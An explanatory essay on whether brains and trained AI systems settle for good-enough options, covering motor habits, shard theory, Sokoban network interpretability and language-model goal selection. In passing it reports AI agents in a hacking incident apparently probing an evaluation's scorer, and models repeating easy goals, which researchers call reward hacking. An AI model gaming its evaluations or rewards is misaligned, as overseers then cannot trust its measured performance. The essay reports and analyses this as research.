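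Satisficing means accepting an option that meets a standard of sufficiency, so a person who tries to find the best answer and miscalculates is not satisficing. But the brain might save effort by computing imprecisely. A project description published by CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, proposes that people adjust the precision of their inference to the demands of their environment, balancing accuracy against the effort of neural computation. If so, a larger reward for accuracy should reduce inference noise. If the noise stays the same however large the reward, it probably reflects a fixed limit, as there seems to be on the number of strategies people can monitor.

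People may also adopt rules that limit the damage from noise. In one experiment reported in *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating* (Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart), 29 people were correct on 76.9 per cent of trials, while optimal inference with the same sensory errors would have been correct on 87.0 per cent. Conditional belief updating means changing a belief only when the new evidence is strong enough. A perfect reasoner would lose accuracy by ignoring weak evidence, but an imprecise one adds noise with every update and can become more accurate by skipping updates that carry little information. Because the threshold serves to make decisions more accurate, it is not a sign of satisficing either.

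### Muscles that keep their old pattern

Movement poses a similar problem, because many combinations of muscles can produce the same force. In 2002, Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan proposed optimal feedback control as a theory of how the brain coordinates muscles. The controller continually estimates the body's state and issues the commands that minimise the expected sum of task error and effort. It therefore tends to correct only deviations that affect the goal.

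Suppose two muscles have to produce 10 units of force together, and each starts at 5. If noise changes them to 7 and 3, the total is still 10, so the controller makes no correction. If noise changes them to 7 and 5, the controller lowers them to about 6 and 4, which restores the total but not each muscle's original force. This explains why skilled movements can vary a great deal in their details and still reach the target.

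Natural movements are a poor test of whether the brain finds the best muscle pattern, because nobody knows exactly what the brain minimises. Proposals include mechanical cost, muscular effort, metabolic energy and discomfort, and *The reserve of joint torque determines movement coordination* notes no consensus on which to include. In *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal* (2012), de Rugy, Loeb and Carroll avoided this problem by changing what the muscles did, so that any sensible controller should have switched to a clearly different pattern.

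Participants pushed against a support with one wrist to move a cursor to 16 targets arranged in a circle. Electrodes recorded the activity of five wrist muscles, and a computer converted it into cursor movements in real time. The researchers could therefore remove a muscle's effect on the cursor while leaving the muscle itself intact.

They did this to one muscle in six people. The muscle's activity rose to 2.87 times its previous level, whereas an efficient controller would have stopped using it and relied more on its neighbours. The activity did not fall even after 768 trials, or about an hour and a half. Participants had found the force they needed to hit the targets, but still produced it with their usual mixture of muscles. As a simplified example, suppose three muscles normally contribute 3, 4 and 3 units, and the middle one stops working. The efficient solution is 5, 0 and 5. Scaling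 up the old pattern gives 5, 6.7 and 5, which also moves the cursor far enough but wastes all the effort of the middle muscle.

In another six-person experiment, the computer made the output of one muscle unusually noisy. The cursor became erratic, but participants used that muscle as much as before.

Participants might have been confused because the force they felt no longer matched the cursor. De Rugy and colleagues therefore weakened a real muscle in seven people by stimulating it electrically while forcibly stretching it. The muscle's activity rose to 1.80 times its previous level on average, whereas an optimal control model predicted 1.17. Scaling up each person's old pattern accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in muscle activity, while the model's predictions accounted for only 6 per cent.

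The brain may have been unable to produce the efficient patterns because it controls muscles in fixed groups called synergies. *Effort minimization and synergistic muscle recruitment for three-dimensional force generation* found that minimising the effort of synergies predicted people's muscle activity better than minimising the effort of individual muscles. To test the synergy explanation, de Rugy and colleagues made the cursor respond as if the forearm were rotated to a different position. People could produce suitable muscle patterns, since they use them naturally when the forearm is in that position, but they still used patterns closer to those for the arm's actual position.

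These experiments are strong evidence that the brain does not quickly find a new best pattern for individual muscles. They are weaker evidence about slow learning, because people practised for no more than about two hours, though that was long enough to learn to hit the targets. The results are also consistent with optimal feedback control at a higher level. The brain might choose the wrist force flexibly and then use a habitual muscle pattern to produce it.

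De Rugy and colleagues describe the old patterns as good enough, but satisficing does not explain all their results. If the participants had been satisficing, with hitting the target as their standard, they should have looked for a new pattern when the noisy muscle started to make their aim worse. They did not, which suggests that they kept the old pattern out of habit.

### A cost for every behaviour

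Any behaviour can be made to look optimal by assuming a large enough penalty for changing it. This weakens the argument that de Rugy's participants were right to keep their old muscle pattern because changing it carried a high penalty.

In the earlier drift-diffusion example, an animal waits two seconds between decisions and earns the most reward with an evidence threshold of 0.65. An animal that uses 0.3 is too hasty, but 0.3 becomes the best threshold if each second of deliberation carries a hidden penalty equal to losing 0.52 drops of juice. An animal that uses 1.0 is too cautious, but that threshold becomes the best if every error feels as bad as losing 0.64 drops. A researcher can therefore make either animal's behavior count as optimal by changing only the assumed penalties.

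In 2012, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called many Bayesian models of the mind "just-so stories", because researchers can adjust their assumptions about people's goals and prior beliefs until the model fits. In 2018, Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed many perceptual tasks in which people fall short of the best performance. They argued that researchers should focus on how people make decisions rather than on whether those decisions are optimal.

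De Rugy and colleagues point out that data used to infer a cost cannot also test whether behaviour is optimal. This limit applies to *Human motor learning dynamics in high-dimensional tasks*, in which Kamboj, Ranganathan and colleagues (2024) fitted a model to six people who learned to steer a cursor with their fingers. The model's weight on effort ranged from about 2.5 to 4.0 across people. These weights may describe the movements well, but because they were fitted to those same movements, they cannot show that each person was minimising the right cost.

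Researchers can answer this objection by measuring costs separately or changing them. In the example, if the wait between decisions becomes ten seconds, the best threshold without a hidden cost is about 1.45. If deliberation really costs the hasty animal 0.52 drops per second, its threshold should rise only from 0.3 to about 0.41. If the animal uses 0.3 out of habit, its threshold should not change. The cost inferred from the first wait therefore predicts a specific threshold for the second, and an experiment could show that prediction to be wrong.

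Lieder and Griffiths accept this requirement and say that assumed limits need independent evidence or a separate test. They also agree with Rahnev that a successful model cannot prove that people are resource-rational. They use optimality to find good hypotheses about mental processes, and they grant that people may be far from rational in some situations.

This defence of the method is sensible, but the stronger claim that people use their resources optimally becomes hard to test. Lieder and Griffiths correctly point out that a heuristic only has to work well on average across the situations to which people are adapted, so a few bad decisions do not refute the claim. But nobody has a list of those situations or knows how common each one was. The procedure also lets researchers revise the assumed costs and try again when a model fails.

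### Changing what the task demands

In *Beyond Suboptimality*, Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025) tested whether people remember so little because remembering more isn't worth the effort. They changed what people needed to remember in an experiment by Jiwon Yeon and Rahnev, in which people glimpsed a grid of coloured circles and picked the most common colour from two or four options. People in the original experiment behaved as if they remembered only one colour. A limit of the brain could explain this, but remembering the other colours was also hardly worth the effort, because the most common colour was always among the options.

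Lee and colleagues added trials that offered only the less common colours. They then compared models in which people keep evidence about the top colour, the top two or all four. Each experiment had 30 new participants, who saw 49 circles for half a second.

| Experiment | Circles of each colour | Colours needed to do well | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 11, 11, 11 | Mostly the top one, then all four | Top one, but with no clear lead |
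| 2 | 20, 17, 9, 3 | Mostly the top two | Top two |
| 3 | 23, 19, 6, 1 | All four | All four |

In the third experiment, half the trials asked people to compare the two rarest colours. The four-colour model beat the two-colour model by 27.6 points on AIC, a measure of model fit. A difference of 3 points is a common minimum for preferring one model. People can evidently retain more than one colour when they need to, so their poor performance in the original task need not reflect a fixed limit.

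It is less clear that people were weighing the benefit of remembering more against the effort it took. Lee and colleagues did not measure that effort, and they changed the displays and the participants along with the task. A display with six circles of one colour and one circle of another may also make the rarer colours easier to compare.

The first two experiments allow a cleaner comparison because the same people did the task with and without the new trials. In Experiment 1, the one-colour model's lead over the four-colour model fell from 2.15 to 1.05 AIC points with the new trials, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that people adapted. In Experiment 2, the two-colour model's lead over the four-colour model fell from 5.17 to 2.49. But the new trials replaced half of the trials used for these comparisons, and AIC differences add up over trials, so each lead would roughly halve even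 if people kept the same strategy. A better test of whether people trade accuracy against effort would keep the displays and the mix of trials the same and vary only the reward for correct answers about rare colours.

Limited resources might also produce a more distinctive pattern than a gradual improvement as rewards rise. Tottori and Kobayashi (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Resource-Induced Phase Transitions in Estimation Strategies*, analysed an organism that tracks a changing quantity using its senses and a noisy memory. It minimises the long-run average of

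Q × (estimation error)<sup>2</sup> + M × (effort of updating memory)<sup>2</sup>

As accuracy becomes more important and Q rises, the best strategy jumps abruptly from ignoring memory to using it. In one example, memory is worth using when Q is 1,000 but not when it is 100. Memory is also worth using only when the senses are moderately unreliable, because an organism with very clear senses hardly needs it and one with very poor senses has little worth storing. If memory were perfect and used no resources, the organism would instead rely on it more and more as its senses got worse.

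Tottori and Kobayashi cite experiments in which people seem to abandon memory at both extremes. These results support the idea that limited resources shape people's strategy, but they do not show which resource is limited. In the model, doubling M, the effort of updating memory, has the same effect on when the organism should switch as doubling F, the strength of the noise in its memory. People who stop using their memory might be avoiding the effort of updating it, or their memory might be too noisy to justify even a small effort.

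## What the comparison with trained AI systems supports

Researchers who study brains have to infer both the objective and the costs from behaviour. Researchers who train an artificial neural network, a program built from simple units and adjustable connections, know exactly which reward they used and can read or delete any connection. This makes it appealing to treat trained networks as evidence about brains, or to use brains to predict what trained networks will do.

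### Learned influences that bid for plans

In 2022, the AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, an account of how people acquire their values. They hoped it would help explain how an AI system might acquire good values. They assume that the cortex starts with mostly random local wiring, that the brain learns by predicting what it will sense next, and that simple inborn circuits produce rewards, which strengthen whatever thoughts and actions led to them.

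Suppose a baby drinks from a pouch of juice. The taste of sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens the habit of reaching for a pouch she can see. Once she can keep track of a pouch behind her, rewards also strengthen the habit of turning round to get it. Pope and Turner use the word "shard" for a group of such influences that similar rewards have strengthened. Each shard is most active in situations like those in which it formed. An active juice shard "bids" for plans, meaning that it makes the baby more likely to choose a plan she expects to end with juice.

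Readers soon compared shard theory to the basal ganglia of the lamprey, where different brain regions send competing bids to the striatum. One reader thought the similarity supported the theory. The support is weak, because many systems with several goals and one body would fit the same description. Neuroscientists can also identify the nuclei that carry the bids, while Pope and Turner do not specify which neurons make up a shard or how the shards' bids combine.

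The outcome can depend on how the bids combine. Suppose a child can fetch juice alone, stay with a friend, or fetch juice with the friend.

| Plan | Juice shard's bid | Friendship shard's bid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch juice alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Stay with the friend | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Fetch juice together | 7 | 6 | 13 |

If the strongest single bid wins, as in the simplest models of the basal ganglia, the child goes alone. If the bids for each plan are added together, the two children go together, even though neither shard bids highest for that plan. Planning also lets one influence prevent another from becoming active. In one of Pope and Turner's examples, a shopper avoids the sweets aisle because seeing the sweets would make them harder to resist.

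A critic with a background in computational neuroscience accepts shard theory as a description of simple systems trained by reward, but thinks it describes people less well, because people also adopt explicit goals through a separate process. They also consider predicted outcomes consciously, which lets every influence on the decision respond to those predictions. More capable AI systems may need explicit goals too, and if they do, describing them as a set of competing habits would be a poor guide to their behaviour.

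Some animal behaviour is also hard to explain by reward learning alone. A first-time mother grooms her young without practice, and rats short of salt are drawn to a cue that predicts extremely salty water. Inborn mechanisms explain both more easily. Another reader asked whether shard theory predicts anything that "the brain is a network trained by reward" does not. That question will be hard to answer until someone works out how to identify a shard and measure its bid.

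### Reward as a training signal and reward as a goal

Turner made a related argument about AI in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target". In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, a reward adjusts a network's connections to make the computations that led to it more likely. The network can learn this way without representing the reward, and it need not come to seek reward.

Suppose a network earns a point whenever it reaches a coin, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. The table shows three things the network could learn to pursue.

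| What the network pursues | In training | If the coin moves to the left | If a button adds points directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right-hand end | Earns every point | Goes right and misses the coin | Ignores the button |
| The coin | Earns every point | Goes left | Ignores the button |
| Points | Earns every point | Goes left | Presses the button |

All three networks score perfectly in training, so a perfect score does not show which one the training has produced. Turner argues that training a network with points does not necessarily make it pursue points. The same caution applies to the monkeys that earned about 98 per cent of the maximum juice. Juice shaped their choices, but that does not mean their brains compare policies by how much juice each one brings.

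Turner's critics reply that a more sophisticated system may learn to predict its rewards, work out what produces them and pursue those causes. People provide evidence for both sides. Most people do not seek heroin, although it would strongly activate their reward system, so they do not simply want whatever would reward them most. But when people plan, they may judge each imagined outcome using a learned estimate of future reward, which would give predicted reward some direct control over their choices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), AI agents in a hacking incident were apparently driven by interest in how an evaluation's scorer worked, which is not quite the same as pursuing a high score.

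### Two routes for one box

Researchers can test some of these ideas by examining a network's internal workings. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyses a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by reinforcement, without being given a model of how the game works.

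The network stores its plan in grids of numbers, with one number per square of the board. A high number in one grid means a box on that square will move down, and a high number in another means it will move right. Taufeeque and colleagues call these grids path channels, though each covers the whole board, not just one candidate action. Erasing what 59 path channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 grids cut it by only 10.5 per cent. The smaller number of grids does not explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut the share by 41.3 per cent.

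The network builds a route forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a route and erase it if it leads nowhere. When a box could leave a square in two directions, the grids for those directions inhibit each other.

To test this inhibition, the researchers designed a puzzle with two equally good routes. Both were about equally active at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When they deleted the connections between the "down" and "right" grids, both routes stayed active. This is the same kind of competition as in the two-unit model of feeding and drinking. The test is cleaner than silencing the inhibitory neurons that control a fly's leg, because deleting the connections leaves everything else in place. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanism in four more networks trained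 from different random starting points.

The route that connects the box to the target first tends to win the competition. Short routes usually connect first because every route grows by only a few squares at a time, but the network does not compare the routes' lengths. A route's strength in the competition does not reflect its length, even though the network lost 0.1 points for each move in training. The researchers used this insight to make the network take the longer of two routes.

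In one sense the network is satisficing, since it settles on the first complete route without checking for a shorter one. But the race favours short routes, so on most puzzles an observer could easily conclude that the network was minimising its moves. The reward in training shaped this race without becoming part of it, which is a modest example of what Turner described. A separate output predicts future reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network has information about the length of its plan but does not use it to choose between routes.

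The network also benefits from extra time, solving 4.7 per cent more puzzles when it could process the opening position ten times before moving. Earlier work found that it often pauses for a few steps before acting, and that its plan changes faster during these pauses. The researchers know the exact penalty for each step, so they could calculate the best length of pause and compare it with the network's. With an animal, they would have to estimate the penalty first.

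### Refusing by default and suppressing copies

A language model, a network trained to predict text, is much harder to analyze. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced part of the process that determines whether its model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They found a group of internal features, or patterns of activity, that represent "can't answer" and are active by default. Other features respond to well-known names and suppress the "can't answer" features. The model therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known names, the model made up an answer about Batkin.

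This resembles disinhibition, since recognising a name permits an answer by suppressing the refusal that normally prevents it. Suppose refusing has a default strength of 10, and the correct answer about Jordan has a strength of 6. Recognising his name lowers the strength of refusing to 2, so the model answers. If it recognises a name but knows little about the person, even a guess with a strength of 3 can win, whether or not it is right.

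The resemblance is limited, because output neurons in the basal ganglia hold back many movements at once, while the "can't answer" features promote one particular reply. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that explanations of this kind rest on effects measured in particular prompts and may not apply to other prompts. Their own analysis of the Sokoban network's connections applies to every puzzle.

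In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the conflict in language models between recalling a fact and copying a falsehood. They gave GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B a false statement, such as that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, and then had them complete the same sentence. Earlier researchers had found that a few attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, favour the fact. Some thought these heads suppressed falsehoods in particular, while others thought they suppressed copying of any kind.

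Strengthening two of these heads in GPT-2 produced an inverted U. The table gives the number of correct answers to 10,000 prompts.

| Strength of the heads (normal = 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65 | 412 | 1,377 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |

Li and Jin proposed a similar curve for the indirect pathway of the basal ganglia, but they had to infer a mouse's normal position on it. Here the researchers could measure six points on the curve, and the normal setting was far to the left of the peak.

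The rise could mean that the heads suppress falsehoods or that they suppress copying in general, because the statement the model could copy was always false. Campregher and colleagues therefore replaced the false statements with true ones. Strengthening the heads now made the models less accurate. At ten times normal strength, both models gave the correct answer less than 70 per cent of the time, even though the prompt had just stated it. The heads evidently suppress copying in general, which improves accuracy only when the text to be copied is wrong.

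Much of the apparent recall in GPT-2 was also a kind of copying, because the subject's name already contained the answer in 62.3 per cent of its prompts. With the heads at ten times their normal strength, GPT-2 was correct on 71 per cent of these prompts but only 23 per cent of the others. The heads' effects also varied with the type of answer. One head in Pythia favoured false answers about places but true ones about languages. Both models are small and old by current standards, so newer ones may handle the conflict differently. Researchers who study the indirect pathway also have to work out what a group of neurons suppresses, and changing which option is correct could help them too.

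### Choosing which potion to brew

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five language models in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, a player chose one of six potions, guessed its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients, and then saw whether the guess was right. A surprise test at the end covered all the potions, and people received no extra payment for learning them.

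People gradually learned several recipes and then tended to practise them in rotation. They succeeded on 40 per cent of their turns and scored 64 per cent on the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on the test, because they kept choosing potions they could already brew. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose potions more as people did, and its average test score was nearly perfect, though its goals were less varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout, but did much better when acrobatic moves replaced the potions.

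Repeating a potion that works can be the best policy, even though it looks like satisficing. Suppose three of the potions have 12 possible recipes each and the other three have 24, and a player never tries the same wrong recipe twice. The table shows the average results of two policies.

| Policy | Success during the game | Success on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Solve one easy potion and repeat it | 96% | 22% |
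| Solve all six, then practise them | 65% | 100% |

Repeating one potion is the best way to get as many successes as possible, but a player who wants to know all the recipes should learn all six. Molinaro and colleagues describe the models' repetition as "reward hacking", meaning that they exploited known solutions to get positive feedback. That may be right, but a model that accepts any good-enough result would behave in the same way, as would one that tends to repeat its earlier text. Making the harder potions worth ten times as many points would help separate these explanations. A model that maximises points should then start trying the harder potions, whereas one that accepts any success should keep making the same potion.

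Some other patterns in the models' choices fit neither explanation. For example, Claude, Gemini and Centaur (a model trained on psychology experiments) tended to favour the first potion on the list, although this brought no benefit. Asking models to reason step by step or to act as a human participant did little to make their choices more like people's. Molinaro and colleagues caution that newer models may behave differently, and Gemini's results show that repeating easy goals is not a general property of language models.

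### Longer reasoning on harder problems

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can see how much they write and which method they use. The preprint *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) treats this text as evidence of whether models use their computation efficiently. Four models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families received records of several on/off variables and of an output that depended on two of them through a known rule. They had to identify those two variables.

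A model can check every pair of variables in turn, or it can go through the records one by one and eliminate the pairs that do not fit. Four variables form 6 pairs, and sixteen form 120. The models mostly checked pairs when there were few variables and used elimination more often as the number grew. They also wrote more on larger problems. Hu and colleagues say that the models' training did not explicitly penalize computation, and they conclude that resource-rational behaviour can emerge without an explicit penalty.

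The results do not establish this. Larger problems contain more to check, so even a model with a fixed method would write more for them. The switch between methods is more interesting, but the researchers did not measure how much text each method would have needed on the same problem. Another language model classified the methods, with 86 per cent accuracy on a sample labelled by people. The models might also have learned from their training text that people solve small and large puzzles differently. Hu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may reflect the models' limited ability to keep track of information rather than a choice about how to use resources.

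In one exception, the models used elimination less often when the rule was XOR, under which the output is on if exactly one of the two variables is on. Hu and colleagues argue that this is because a record eliminates fewer pairs under XOR than under AND, where both variables have to be on, but XOR records can eliminate more on average. Suppose 8 of 16 variables are on in a record. If the output is also on, 28 of the 120 pairs remain possible under AND and 64 under XOR. If the output is off, 92 remain under AND and 56 under XOR. With every pair equally likely at the start, an average of about 77 pairs remain under AND and 60 under XOR. XOR may instead be harder to keep track of, because AND sometimes lets a model cross off single variables, while XOR requires it to remember relationships between them.

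A direct test would penalize the models for each word of reasoning and vary the penalty. If the models trade accuracy against computation, a larger penalty should shift them towards whichever method needs less text, even on problems of the same size. If their method depends only on how a problem looks, changing the penalty should not affect which method they use.

### Algorithms with an aspiration level

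In some learning algorithms, programmers build in a standard of sufficiency. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyse one called Risk-sensitive Satisficing. It repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it does not know, and gives each option a value:

value = share of past choices × (average reward so far − aspiration level)

The algorithm then picks the option with the highest value. Suppose the aspiration level is 0.6, and the algorithm has chosen option A 80 times and option B 20 times.

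| Average rewards so far | Value of A | Value of B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.5, B 0.4 | −0.08 | −0.04 | B |
| A 0.7, B 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.06 | A |

In the top row, neither option is good enough, so the algorithm tries the less familiar one, even though it has given less reward so far. In the bottom row, both are good enough, so the algorithm stays with the familiar one, even though the other one looks better.

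The aspiration level determines how well this works. If the two best options give average rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, only the best one meets a level of 0.7, so satisficing becomes the same as optimising. But a learner would have to know both averages in advance to set the level there. Shinriki and colleagues also simulated eight options with a level of 1.0, which practically no option could meet. The algorithm never settled on an option, and its losses kept growing. A version that lowered its level in response to the evidence, as Simon's chooser does, lost less.

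The formula also makes the unusual prediction that an abandoned option's estimated reward moves toward the aspiration level. The algorithm behaves as if it estimated each option's reward by taking a weighted average of the mean reward it has observed and its aspiration level, with less weight on the observed mean as the option's share of past choices falls. Suppose an option was chosen in 50 of the first 100 choices and gave an average reward of 0.2. With an aspiration level of 0.6, its estimate is 0.4. If the algorithm then doesn't choose it again before choice 1,000, the estimate rises to 0.58 without any new evidence. Researchers could check whether animals' estimates of neglected options change like this, though ordinary forgetting could produce a similar pattern.

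Nobody built an aspiration level into the Sokoban network or GPT-5. They may have learned something that works like one, but repeating a successful choice doesn't show that they have. Researchers would need to find the level inside the network, or predict how behaviour changes when options get better or worse.

### Why settling for enough does not carry over

Animals and trained networks differ in ways that affect when they should stop looking for something better.

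| | Animal | Sokoban network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What trains it | Inborn and learned rewards, on top of evolution | Game points, minus 0.1 per move | Predicting text, often followed by rewards for good answers |
| What it controls | One body | One player on a board | Text, sometimes in many copies at once |
| What computing costs it | Energy and time | Points for each extra move | Often nothing in training, though its operators pay for power |
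| Learning during use | Connections keep changing | Connections stay fixed, but activity carries over | Connections usually stay fixed, but earlier text can guide later answers |

The Sokoban network is most like a brain when it must choose between incompatible actions, as an animal must. A box cannot move down and right at once, so the signal for one direction has to suppress the signal for the other. A language model can often describe both options in one reply, so it may not need this competition. The Sokoban result suggests that training can easily produce mutual inhibition when outputs conflict, but it does not show that brains acquired theirs in the same way.

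Even if brains settle for a sufficient option, that would not show that trained AI systems will too. It is also uncertain whether brains do settle, because animals can fall short of the best option for other reasons. In the earlier example, where each look at an offer reduces the animal's total reward, the best acceptance threshold is 0.8 when the reduction is 0.02 and 0.98 when it is only 0.0002. A system that needs little computation for each look could follow the same rule as the animal and still reject nearly everything the animal would accept.

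Engineers can also train a network for far more trials than an animal could complete, and keep adjusting its connections for even small gains long after an animal would have stopped improving. Even a system that satisfices may have a high threshold for what counts as sufficient, as the algorithm with an aspiration level of 1.0 does.

A system trained on reward does not necessarily maximise it. The Sokoban network lost points for every move and still did not learn to compare the lengths of its routes. To find out why, researchers could train copies of the network with penalties of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 point per move, then test them on puzzles where the longer route connects first. If the copies with larger penalties choose the shorter route, the original network probably ignored length because taking a longer route lost it too few points. If all the copies still choose the longer route, the network's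 design may make lengths hard to compare, or the training puzzles may have included too few cases where the longer route connects first.
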